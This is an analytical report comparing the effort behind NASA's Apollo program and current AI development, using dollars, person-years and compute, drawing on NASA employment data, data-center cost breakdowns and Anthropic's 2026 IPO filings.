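# Measuring effort in labor-intensive Apollo and compute-intensive AI: dollars, researcher-years and effective compute

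## Why the effort behind Apollo and AI is hard to compare

Between 1960 and 1973, NASA spent $25.8 billion (about $309 billion in 2025 dollars) on the Apollo program to land people on the Moon, according to the Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Spending on artificial intelligence (AI) is now much larger. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a draft for a Brookings Institution conference, reports the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company), which is their spending on long-lived assets such as servers and data centers. The total rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and the paper gives a projection above $800 billion for 2026.

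That projection fits what the companies have told investors. In late October 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the industry's capital spending, put the planned spending of the four companies other than Oracle at $720–740 billion for the year. So a handful of firms will probably spend more than twice as much in one year as the United States spent on going to the Moon.

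TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* compares nearly $1.6 trillion of investment in AI since 2013, a figure from Reuters, with $250–300 billion for Apollo. *America's $1T AI Gamble*, from the economics newsletter Apricitas, shows that AI is also far ahead of Apollo as a share of the economy. By the usual account, most of Apollo's money paid for people's work, while most AI money buys chips, power and buildings for a comparatively small research staff. If that is right, a dollar spent on one buys something rather different from a dollar spent on the other, and total spending may be a poor guide to effort, meaning the resources people put into reaching a technical goal.

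### Why forecasters want a common unit

One reason to compare the effort behind Apollo and AI is to forecast when researchers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Forecasters have no earlier AGI to learn from, but they can look at what other ambitious projects took.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson estimates from several groups of comparable undertakings, which forecasters call reference classes, how likely such an effort is to succeed in a given period. He then weighs the groups by how much they resemble AI research. The group he finds most informative consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to develop. He collected eleven past achievements, with a median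 completion time of 75 years, and warns that a list of successes makes the odds look better than they are.

His reviewers suggested other groups, including one of "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold and flying to the Moon. The Moon example shows the trouble with using elapsed time to measure effort. Getting there took thousands of years if the clock starts with the first person who wished to go, but about eight if it starts in April 1961, when President Kennedy asked his government whether it had "a chance of beating the Soviets". Neither figure reflects how hard people were working in the meantime.

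Davidson therefore runs his calculation on other inputs as well as on time. He treats each further unit of input as an attempt that might have produced AGI. Every failure lowers his estimate of the chance that the next attempt succeeds, and the forecast for a future year depends on how many more attempts the field will make by then. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research institute that tracks AI trends, sets out the units he tried:

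- a calendar year;
- a 1% rise in the total researcher-years so far, where a researcher-year is one person doing research or development full time for a year;
- a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute, meaning the quantity of computation, that anyone has used to develop an AI system.

He counts in percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will require. Moving from calendar years to the other units could raise his estimate by a factor of two to four, so Apollo can inform a calculation like this only if someone can express Apollo's effort in the same unit.

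### What the two projects are

Apollo had a definite end, and its goal of landing people on the Moon made success easy to recognize. NASA and its contractors developed the Saturn family of rockets, the command and service module that carried the crew to lunar orbit and home, and the lunar module that took two astronauts down to the surface. NASA completed six landings, the first in 1969. Its budget proposal in 1973 requested no more money for the program, on the grounds that Apollo had met its objectives.

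AGI has no such finish line. Davidson defines it more strictly than the rough definition above, as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Other authors use weaker or different definitions. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser writes that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning "has slipped". A loose definition makes both success and effort hard to measure, since it leaves open which spending counts toward the goal.

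Most of the current money goes into large AI models and the machinery around them. A large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, is a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training. Specialized chips run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each step the model predicts the next fragment of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the numbers slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Further training on conversations and on tasks with checkable answers makes it useful. The developer then stops adjusting the numbers and releases the model.

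Running the finished model is called inference. Every answer takes new computation, so the cost of inference grows with use, whereas the developer pays for a training run once. Before a large training run, researchers also carry out many smaller ones to find out which ideas work, a use of the chips that is less visible from outside. These three uses are called training compute, experimental compute and inference compute, and all of them can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations.

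This is why AI spending appears on balance sheets largely as physical assets. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a 200-megawatt campus that holds roughly 1,170 racks of AI chips and uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 American households. Each Saturn V rocket flew only once, but a rack of chips can train a model this year and answer customers' questions the next. That flexibility is useful to the owner, but it makes it hard to say what the money was for.

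### Effort and progress, rates and totals

Effort is what people put into a project, and progress is the result. Progress can come years after the effort. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and fell as the work moved from development into production and flights. Forecasters have to keep the two separate because they infer progress from effort. If the measure of effort already includes some of the results, then "more effort brings more progress" is true by construction, and forecasters learn nothing from finding that it holds.

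A second confusion is between a yearly rate and a cumulative total. Apollo's $309 billion covers the whole program. Spread over thirteen years, it averages about $24 billion a year. The $800 billion for AI is one year's spending. Depending on how one pairs the numbers, AI is either a few times larger than Apollo or more than thirty times larger:

| Comparison | AI | Apollo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
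| One year of AI against all of Apollo | $800 billion (2026 projection, five firms) | $309 billion | 2.6 |
| One year of AI against an average Apollo year | $800 billion (2026 projection, five firms) | $24 billion | about 34 |
| Cumulative total against cumulative total | over $2 trillion (four firms, all years) | $309 billion | about 6.5 |

The cumulative AI figure, which comes from Fitzgerald, overstates AI spending because it includes everything the four companies ever built, much of it before anyone was training large language models. Over $515 billion of it, roughly a quarter, dates from the first nine months of 2026. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* gives $230.4 billion for the five firms' latest quarter, or about $2.5 billion a day. At that pace, they would match Apollo's entire cost in about four months.

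Whether to compare totals or rates depends on the question. Totals are more useful for someone who thinks a goal requires a certain amount of work, regardless of when people do it, while rates show how fast the work is going now. Annual spending on capital exceeds the resources used that year, because a server bought in 2026 keeps working for several years.

Apollo had no paying customers, and nearly all of its budget served one goal, although some of it paid for repeat landings after the first had succeeded. The AI companies are building both for paying users and for research. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!*, a Turkish press report on their first nine months of 2026, links building by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet to demand for their cloud services, which rent computing to other businesses, and Meta's partly to its social media. The totals above include all of this spending. Counting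 the full $800 billion as effort toward AGI would greatly overstate that effort, but excluding everything that serves customers would also be wrong, because revenue from customers helps pay for the research and the same chips can do both jobs.

The AI totals are also uncertain. The Turkish report puts the four companies' spending in those nine months at $496.7 billion, at least $18 billion less than Fitzgerald's figure for the same firms and period, probably because they define capital spending differently. Projections have changed more. Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft put American AI investment over 2025–2032 at about $10.3 trillion, but by October he had revised it to about $9 trillion, according to the Indian Express' *AI’s trillion-dollar bet*. The difference is about four times the cost of Apollo. The Planetary Society's Apollo figures, by contrast, come mostly from NASA's budget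 records of money it had already committed.

Apollo and AI are hard to compare partly because one agency kept Apollo's books and none does so for AI. The historian Adam Tooze makes a related objection to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), the Arabic version of one of his columns, he argues that the bomb project was a model of state-run industrial policy, while the leading actors today are businessmen with large conflicts of interest and, increasingly, Wall Street. The objection also applies to Apollo, which was a state project too. A comparison is still possible, but someone has to decide which companies, and which parts of them, to include in the AI figures.

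### Three candidate measures and three tests

The last distinction is between paying people to do the work (labor) and paying for the equipment they use (capital). Apollo is the standard example of a labor-intensive project. AI is compute-intensive, so its spending goes mainly to chips and to the buildings and power that run them. Apricitas reports that since late 2022 American technology companies have gone from hiring rapidly and owning little to hiring hardly at all and investing heavily. The two categories overlap, however. A rocket is equipment, but a large part of its price is the pay of the people who designed and assembled it, and the same is true, to some extent, of a chip.

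Effort can be measured in dollars, researcher-years or effective compute. The dollar measure includes all the money spent on the goal, whatever it bought. Researcher-years are the number of people doing research and development multiplied by the years they work on it. Effective compute is the amount of computation used multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation.

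Dollars, labor and machine work can give different comparisons of effort, even for a small job. Two neighbors each spend $3,000 on a drainage trench. The first hires three laborers with shovels at $200 a day each, and they finish in five days. The second rents an excavator at $1,300 a day and pays a driver $200 a day, and the job takes two days. The two jobs are equal in dollars, but the first takes fifteen person-days of labor and no machine work, while the second takes two person-days and two excavator-days. If the driver later finds a way to dig the same trench in half the passes, each excavator-day would count twice as much in an "effective" measure. A third neighbor who wants a trench twice as long, and knows only that the others paid $3,000, can estimate her bill but not whether the job will take four days or ten.

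Choosing among the measures takes some standard to hold them to. Three tests seem reasonable, and each rules something out.

To pass the coverage test, a measure must apply to both projects. A quantity that exists for AI but has no sensible counterpart in a 1960s rocket program can't be used to draw lessons from one project for the other. Compute is the obvious worry, since machine arithmetic was a small part of what Apollo needed.

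A measure passes the input test if it counts what goes into a project and leaves out the results. Perplexity, a score for how poorly a language model predicts text (lower is better), fails because two developers could reach the same score on very different budgets. It measures progress. *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement from OpenAI, proposes perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for standards that developers could share, and it may serve well for that purpose. Effective compute is harder to classify because its physical half is plainly an input, while algorithmic efficiency is a result of earlier research.

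A measure passes the *prediction test* if more of it goes with more progress. Calendar years pass the other two tests easily but do badly on this one. Measured in calendar years, Apollo's effort was the same in 1961, near the start of the program, as in 1966, when spending peaked. Davidson reduces the problem slightly by counting a year only if some research happened in it.

The prediction test matters most to a forecaster, but it is the hardest to run because Apollo happened once, at one level of funding, and succeeded. The nearest thing to a comparison group is NASA's other programs. The Planetary Society argues that Apollo had the money it needed when it needed it, that few later NASA programs did, and that most later programs missed their original schedules as a result. That would favor dollars as a predictor, counting their timing as well as the total. But the Society campaigns for space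 exploration, so it has some stake in this conclusion, and the later programs may have run late for reasons that more money would not have fixed.

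## What Apollo's money paid for

The usual breakdown of Apollo's cost makes the program look like a hardware purchase. The Planetary Society divides the $25.8 billion into $8.1 billion for spacecraft, $9.4 billion for launch vehicles, $3.1 billion for development and operations, and $5.2 billion for "Ground Facilities, Salaries, & Overhead". Only the last category mentions pay, so the labels, taken literally, imply that less than a fifth of the money went to people.

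The labels are misleading because NASA's accounts sorted money by program rather than by what it bought. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* reconstructs the yearly costs from the budget documents that NASA sent to Congress. It splits the $5.2 billion into $1.81 billion for construction, $2.46 billion for running the facilities and for overhead, and $0.92 billion for the tracking network. The salaries in that total are those of NASA's own staff. Outside companies built nearly all of the spacecraft and rockets, and their workers' wages were part of the price NASA paid. The pay of an engineer at Grumman Aircraft, which developed the lunar module, therefore counts as "spacecraft".

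So the cost table can't show how much of the money went to people. Employment records come closer.

### Who did the work

NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, did most of its research in its own laboratories, with about 8,000 employees and $100 million a year. By 1967 NASA was spending fifty times as much with only about four and a half times the staff, because the extra money went to contractors. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976), a compilation of the agency's own statistics, reports that contractors were receiving 90 percent of NASA's annual spending by fiscal year 1962.

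Their employment figures, which are approximate counts for June 30 of each year, show how fast the workforce grew and how early it began to shrink:

| Year | NASA employees | Contractor employees | Total | Scientists and engineers in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10,200 | 36,500 | 46,700 | 10,800 |
| 1961 | 17,500 | 57,500 | 75,000 | 18,400 |
| 1962 | 23,700 | 115,500 | 139,200 | 33,200 |
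| 1963 | 29,900 | 218,400 | 248,300 | 59,200 |
| 1964 | 32,500 | 347,100 | 379,600 | 81,200 |
| 1965 | 34,300 | 376,700 | 411,000 | 86,100 |
| 1966 | 36,000 | 360,000 | 396,000 | 91,700 |
| 1967 | 36,200 | 272,900 | 309,100 | 79,300 |
| 1968 | 35,000 | 211,200 | 246,200 | 65,100 |

Employment at NASA and its contractors peaked in 1965, four years before the first landing, with contractors supplying 92 percent of the workforce. By the time of the landing, well over 150,000 of these jobs were gone, nearly all of them at the contractors. The number of scientists and engineers peaked in 1966 and fell more slowly than total employment.

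Scientists and engineers made up 21 percent of the 411,000 people in 1965, and their share never rose much above a quarter. They were more common inside NASA (39 percent) than at the contractors (19 percent), which makes sense because NASA wanted enough in-house expertise to conceive projects, write specifications and supervise the companies, while the companies also had to make things. The rest of NASA's employees in mid-1965 were trades and labor staff (20 percent of all employees), clerical staff (18 percent), technical support such as technicians and draftsmen (12 percent) and professional administrators (11 percent).

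There is no equally detailed breakdown for the contractors, but industry statistics give a rough idea. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's yearbook, *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1967* (1967), 236,000 of the 505,000 people in missile and space jobs in 1965 were production workers, or 47 percent. Many of those jobs were in military missiles, so the share on NASA contracts may have been different. Still, machinists, welders and assemblers probably outnumbered engineers by two to one among contractors.

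### Launch sites, test stands and computers

Apollo also needed buildings and equipment that did not exist in 1960. In its first ten years NASA committed $2.5 billion to constructing facilities, about 8 percent of the roughly $32 billion it committed overall. It built four major new installations. Kennedy Space Center in Florida, including the Saturn V launch complex, cost $898 million. The Mississippi Test Facility, where engineers test-fired the rocket's stages before shipping them to Florida, cost $266 million. Together the two sites accounted for nearly half of the construction money.

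Construction averaged 17 percent of the money Congress appropriated to NASA in fiscal years 1959 to 1964 and 2 percent in 1965 to 1968. Congress had appropriated about 82 percent of the ten-year construction total by fiscal 1964, but NASA paid out 61 percent of its construction money after that year, with payments peaking in fiscal 1966.

Apollo on its own has a similar profile. By Dreier's yearly figures, construction was 28 percent of the program's cost in fiscal 1963, 7 percent over the whole program, and nothing after 1968. Apollo was therefore more capital-intensive in its first few years than its overall reputation suggests, because NASA had to pay for the launch pads before most of the workforce could use them.

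The construction account leaves out some of the capital, because NASA also bought equipment with its research and development money. Van Nimmen and colleagues put the total value of NASA's land, buildings, equipment and unfinished work at $4.4 billion by mid-1968, about 14 percent of what the agency had committed by then. This figure slightly overstates the new investment because it includes laboratories inherited from NASA's predecessor agency.

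The cost of computers is harder to determine because Dreier's table has no line for them. He leaves the guidance and navigation computers out of his total for the lunar module, and the machines on the ground presumably fall under tracking, operations and facilities. The whole tracking line, which also covered antennas and ground stations, came to less than 4 percent of Apollo's cost. Computing can't have been more than a small part of the total, even if it was indispensable to the landings.

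The construction appropriation also paid wages. In 1965 it funded the jobs of about 52,000 people, or about 13 percent of the 411,000 workers.

### How much went to wages

No one seems to have published the payroll of all Apollo contractors, so the share of the money that went to wages has to be estimated. The simplest estimate uses the peak year. Congress appropriated $5.25 billion for NASA for fiscal 1965, which ended on June 30 of that year, or about $12,800 for each of 411,000 workers.

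The aerospace industry paid $9.5 billion in wages and salaries to 1,133,000 employees in 1965, or about $8,400 each. If the people on NASA's programs earned the industry average, their pay was 66 percent of the appropriation. A lower estimate assumes they all earned the wage of a production worker in an aircraft plant, which was $3.14 an hour according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, each would have earned about $6,500 a year, and their total pay would have been 51 percent of the appropriation.

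A single year is an unreliable basis for this estimate, because NASA's spending per worker changed a great deal, from less than $9,000 in fiscal 1960 to about $19,200 in fiscal 1968. Wages did not rise nearly that fast. NASA probably paid many bills some time after contractors had done the work, so payments lagged behind employment as it rose and fell. Averaging over the whole period removes most of this distortion. From fiscal 1960 to 1968 NASA paid out $30.3 billion, and the yearly headcounts in the table add up to 2.25 million. That is $13,500 per worker per year, of which wages would make up 62 percent if workers earned the 1965 industry average.

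Industry payroll data give a lower estimate. Payrolls were 46 percent of the aerospace industry's sales in 1965, so if NASA's contractors were typical, just under half of each dollar they received went to their own employees.

The 46 percent and the 62 percent are both reasonable. They differ largely because an aerospace company's payroll leaves out its suppliers' workers, while NASA's employment count includes many of them. About 21 percent of the people NASA counted in 1965 produced materials and supplies. Of the aerospace industry's $20.7 billion in sales, $11.5 billion was value that the companies added, and payroll made up over 80 percent of that. The other $9.2 billion went mostly to suppliers. If half of it eventually became wages, labor's share of sales would rise from 46 to 68 percent.

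Anyone comparing Apollo with AI therefore has to count labor equally far back in both supply chains. It would be unfair to count the wages of the people who made Apollo's aluminum as labor while treating every dollar spent on a chip as capital.

Profits don't change the estimate much. The fifty aerospace companies in the yearbook's financial tables earned about 6 percent of sales before tax in 1965, and 3.2 percent after tax. Contractors' fees on NASA work may have differed somewhat, but even at double the pre-tax figure, most of the money would have gone to wages, materials and overhead.

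Most of Apollo's money probably paid for people's work. The best single estimate is around 60 percent, and the plausible range runs from just under half to about two thirds. These figures are uncertain because they all apply industry averages to the whole of NASA, and Apollo's share could be higher or lower. Apollo's contractors did more development than the typical aircraft plant, which would raise the wage share. But the program also accounted for about 72 percent of NASA's construction in those years, more than its share of the agency's total spending, which would lower it.

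Most of Apollo's money did not go to engineers and technicians. Even if every scientist and engineer had earned twice the average wage, which is a generous assumption, they would have received 42 percent of the pay and roughly a quarter of all the money. Technicians would add something to that. If contractors employed technicians in the same proportion as NASA did, engineers and technicians together would make up a third of the workforce. The rest of the wage bill went to the people who built things, ran the offices and kept the sites working. It is fair to call Apollo labor-intensive, as long as the term doesn't suggest that the program was largely research.

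### Apollo's share of the person-years

The 2.25 million from the headcounts can also serve as an estimate of labor in person-years (one person working full time for a year), assuming that each June 30 count was typical of its year and that everyone worked full time. The contractor figures included in it are rough for the early years, when NASA had no system for collecting them. Scientists and engineers supplied about 525,000 of the 2.25 million, though not all of them did research.

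These totals cover all of NASA, including its weather satellites, planetary probes and aeronautics. Van Nimmen and colleagues write that the Moon landing was never more than 60 percent of the agency's effort. That looks slightly low, because dividing Dreier's yearly Apollo costs by NASA's total commitments gives 65 percent in 1964, 58 percent in 1965 and 67 percent in 1967. The difference may arise because Dreier assigns Apollo a share of the costs of buildings, overhead and tracking. On either estimate, it would be wrong to credit Apollo with NASA's whole workforce.

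People often attribute NASA's whole workforce to Apollo. The journalist Charles Fishman, who wrote the Apollo history *One Giant Leap*, gives a figure of 410,000 people, and WJCT's *'One Giant Leap' Explores The Herculean Effort Behind The 1969 Moon Landing* repeats it, spread over some 20,000 companies. That is almost exactly NASA's peak employment across all its programs. If Apollo's share of the workforce matched its share of the money, about 240,000 people were working on it in mid-1965. Employment records by program office put human spaceflight at 69 percent of the total, or about 285,000, but that includes Gemini, the program of two-man flights in Earth orbit that preceded Apollo. More than 285,000 different people must have worked on Apollo over the whole program, since workers came and went, but annual headcounts can't show how many.

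Applying Apollo's share of the money to each year's employment gives about 1.35 million person-years from 1960 to 1968. The landings came after that. NASA's total workforce had fallen to about 150,000 by 1971, and if it declined steadily and a little over a third of it worked on Apollo, the three years from 1969 add roughly 200,000. The total is then about 1.55 million person-years:

| Step | Person-years |
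|---|---|
| All NASA programs, 1960–68 | 2.25 million |
| Apollo's part, 1960–68 | 1.35 million |
| Apollo, 1969–71 (rough) | 0.2 million |
| Apollo, 1960–71 | about 1.55 million |

In the Los Angeles Times' *50 years ago, thousands of everyday heroes made sure America won* (2019), Fishman estimates that each of Apollo's 2,500 hours of spaceflight took a million hours of work on the ground, or 2.5 billion hours in total. That equals 25,000 working lifetimes at his figure of 100,000 hours each. When an interviewer on HEC Media's *Talking with Authors* put the total at 2.8 billion hours, Fishman accepted the figure. At 2,000 hours a year, the two totals equal 1.25 million and 1.4 million person-years.

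The estimate from NASA's records is 10 to 25 percent higher than Fishman's, which is close for numbers this rough. The match also suggests that his hours, unlike his headcount, cover only Apollo, since 2.25 million person-years for all of NASA would be 4.5 billion hours. Fishman probably started from the same NASA employment figures, though, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

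## What AI money pays for

About 60 percent of Apollo's money ended up as wages. The share for AI depends heavily on which company's accounts are used. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google buy chips and construct buildings for them. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly rent that computing and pay staff to do research with it.

Cloud companies' and AI developers' accounts partly cover the same machines, so adding them together counts some money twice. Suppose a cloud company buys a rack of AI chips for $4 million and rents it to a developer for $1.2 million a year. The cloud company correctly records $4 million of capital expenditure in the year of purchase, and the developer correctly records $6 million of rent for the same rack over the next five years.

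The usual totals count the capital spending of the five big cloud and internet firms, so they leave out chips owned by separate financing companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes companies that exist only to borrow money, buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and the chipmaker Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic published its accounts.

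### What a data center costs

The 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh describes would cost about $8.2 billion to build: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data center that houses it, and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. Most of the equipment cost is for 1,170 racks of chips, which at about $4 million each come to $4.7 billion, more than half the cost of the campus.

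The $8.2 billion doesn't include electricity, which is a running cost. A campus that draws 200 megawatts around the clock uses about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price for a large American industrial customer, the bill would be about $140 million a year. To compare this yearly bill fairly with the $8.2 billion, the table below spreads the cost of each asset over the years it lasts, assuming five years for computing equipment and twenty for everything else. It ignores interest.

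| Item | Cost to build | Share of building cost | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% | $1.12 billion | 81% |
| Data center facility | $2.2 billion | 27% | $0.11 billion | 8% |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | 5% | $0.02 billion | 1% |
| Electricity | none | none | $0.14 billion | 10% |

Chips therefore make up a larger share of the campus's cost over time than of its construction budget. If the equipment became obsolete after three years instead of five, it would account for about 87 percent of the yearly cost.

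Very little of this is pay for people on the site. Two hundred permanent staff at $150,000 each would add $30 million a year, or about 2 percent. But the Apollo estimate also counted wages at suppliers. Here, electricians and builders earn part of the $2.6 billion for the facility and its power. If half of that went to wages, those wages would make up 16 percent of the campus's cost. The price of the chips also covers the pay of the engineers who designed them, but chip makers' large profits make that part hard to estimate.

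### Anthropic's accounts

The public used to learn about developers' costs mainly from leaks and press reports. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) changed that for one leading company. Anthropic filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, and it contains the prospectus required before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic updated the accounts on November 2 to cover the third quarter.

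Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but that figure is no use for measuring effort. Of the total, $94.3 billion came from a change in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, and of similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rises, these notes become more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss for the company, even though it did not spend that money.

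Operating costs are a better guide. According to published figures, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were $16.98 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up $8.95 billion of that, or 53 percent.

The share differed in other periods. The 2025 figures come from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The third-quarter 2026 figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by an investment research firm.

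| Period | Compute and infrastructure | All operating costs | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $3.30 billion | 71% |
| All of 2025 | $7.3 billion | $12.65 billion | 58% |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.98 billion | 53% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion | $17.52 billion | 56% |

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill almost quadrupled, but compute's share of total costs fell by 18 points. Two other costs grew much faster. Hindustan Times reports that sales, marketing and partnership costs rose from $120 million to $3.2 billion, mostly because of fees to the cloud companies and other partners that resell Claude. Employee stock pay rose from $286 million to $2.2 billion. Without these two items, compute would have been roughly four fifths of costs in the first half of 2025 and a little over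 three quarters a year later.

Reseller fees and marketing campaigns do not bring AGI closer. A developer that sells more through resellers will look less compute-intensive even if its research has not changed.

Two expenses distort Anthropic's compute share for the third quarter, in opposite directions. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations. Excluding that charge raises the compute share from 56 to 64 percent. The article also reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion of the quarter's compute money on short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The higher price increased the compute bill without a matching increase in computation.

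CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $18.8 billion over the nine months to September, or 54.5 percent of its $34.5 billion in operating costs.

### What the computing was for

Computing makes up more than half of Anthropic's costs, but part of that computing serves customers. Anthropic reported a "cost of revenue" of $2.38 billion for the first half of 2026, equal to 27 percent of its compute bill. This is essentially the cost of running Claude for paying customers.

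The rest has to be estimated, because Anthropic manages its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool between training and research. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Shane Downing estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the compute bill, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic's own use includes everything from research code to office work, so the share spent on research could be somewhat lower.

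Serving customers took up to 44 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025. That share later fell even though revenue grew fourteenfold, partly because Claude became cheaper to run. Scarcity may also have contributed, since Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it had. With more chips, it might have used many of them to answer customers, and the research share would have been smaller. The two thirds that went to research may therefore reflect a shortage as well as the company's priorities.

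Epoch AI found a similar split at OpenAI. Its 2025 analysis *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, which relies largely on press reports, estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion (roughly 70 percent) going to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. The analysis also separates the final training runs of released models from other research and development, which Anthropic's accounts do not allow. Those runs took a minority of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, training runs for models OpenAI did not release, and other research.

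Measuring effort by the size of the largest training run, as one of Davidson's calculations does, can miss growth in experiments. A developer could double its experiments without changing the size of its biggest run.

### What the staff cost

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Headcount had grown by about 170 percent in a year, so it was just under 2,000 a year earlier. If it grew at a steady rate, the company averaged about 3,300 employees in the first half of 2026.

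Stock pay in that half-year was $2.2 billion, or 13 percent of operating costs, and averaged nearly $700,000 per employee.

Cash pay has to be estimated. At an assumed $400,000 per employee per year, including benefits and payroll taxes, 3,300 people would cost about $0.65 billion in six months, bringing total pay to $2.85 billion, or 17 percent of operating costs. The accounts also put an upper limit on total pay. Operating costs other than compute came to $8.03 billion, and at least $2.7 billion of that was fees to partners, which had risen by that much in a year. This leaves at most $5.3 billion for pay, offices, lawyers, data and everything else, so pay can't have been more than 31 percent of operating costs, whatever salaries one assumes.

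The recorded stock pay is too low, however. Many Anthropic employees hold restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that they receive once two conditions are met. The first is staying at the company, over four years for most awards. The second depended on Anthropic's public offering. Until that offering became probable in the accounting sense, Anthropic recorded no expense for these units, even though employees were already working to earn them.

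NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports employee stock costs that Anthropic had not yet recorded. If the offering had closed on June 30, Anthropic would have recorded an extra $2.9 billion that day for work employees had already done. It would have recorded a further $23.7 billion for restricted stock units over an average of about 2.1 years. Other stock awards account for $3.1 billion more, over an average of 1.3 years.

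Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that regulators had declared its registration effective, and it set a price of $83 a share. It expected the sale to close two days later, so its fourth-quarter accounts should include the catch-up charge. The charge will make Anthropic look suddenly more labor-intensive even if its work hasn't changed, and anyone who estimates effort from quarterly accounts will have to correct for it.

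After the catch-up, the outstanding awards imply roughly $14 billion a year of stock pay for a few thousand people, excluding new grants. CNN Chile reports about five times as much, $69.8 billion, in purchase and lease commitments due in the twelve months after September 30, nearly all of it for computing.

Anthropic can leave some of its contracts early. A deal with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion lets either side leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the other contracts are harder to leave. Total commitments were $895.4 billion in the November 2 filing and $900.9 billion in the version described in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). About half of the money is due by the end of 2030.

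Stock pay also has two values, because companies generally record it at what the shares were worth when granted, while employees receive whatever the shares are worth later. Sacra lists a valuation of $61.5 billion for Anthropic in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. Someone who received shares at the earlier valuation may have gained more than ten times the recorded amount, even allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between. The recorded figure is closer to what Anthropic thought it was giving up to hire the person. The later figure includes a large investment gain, which reflects changes in the share price more than the amount of work anyone did.

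### Compute per dollar of research pay

The comparison closest to the usual claim about AI is between spending on researchers' computing and their pay. The accounts allow a rough version of this comparison. Tom's Hardware estimates that research compute cost $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. For pay, the simplest choice is to count every employee as a researcher, which overstates research pay because Anthropic also employs salespeople, lawyers and accountants.

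| Treatment of stock pay | Staff cost | Research compute per dollar of staff cost | Compute share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pay only | $0.65 billion | about $9 | 90% |
| Cash pay and recorded stock pay | $2.85 billion | about $2 | 68% |
| The same, plus the whole $2.9 billion catch-up | $5.75 billion | about $1 | 51% |

The middle row is the most reasonable, though it probably still overstates labor's share. If two thirds of the pay went to research staff, Anthropic would have spent about $3 on research compute for each dollar of research pay. The bottom row is an extreme case because it charges the full $2.9 billion to six months, although that sum covers work going back to the start of each award.

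This can be checked without assuming anything about salaries. Subtracting the cost of revenue and sales and marketing from operating costs leaves $11.4 billion for research and development and general administration combined. Compute was at least $5.93 billion, or 52 percent, of that. Its share of research and development alone was higher, because the $11.4 billion includes administration.

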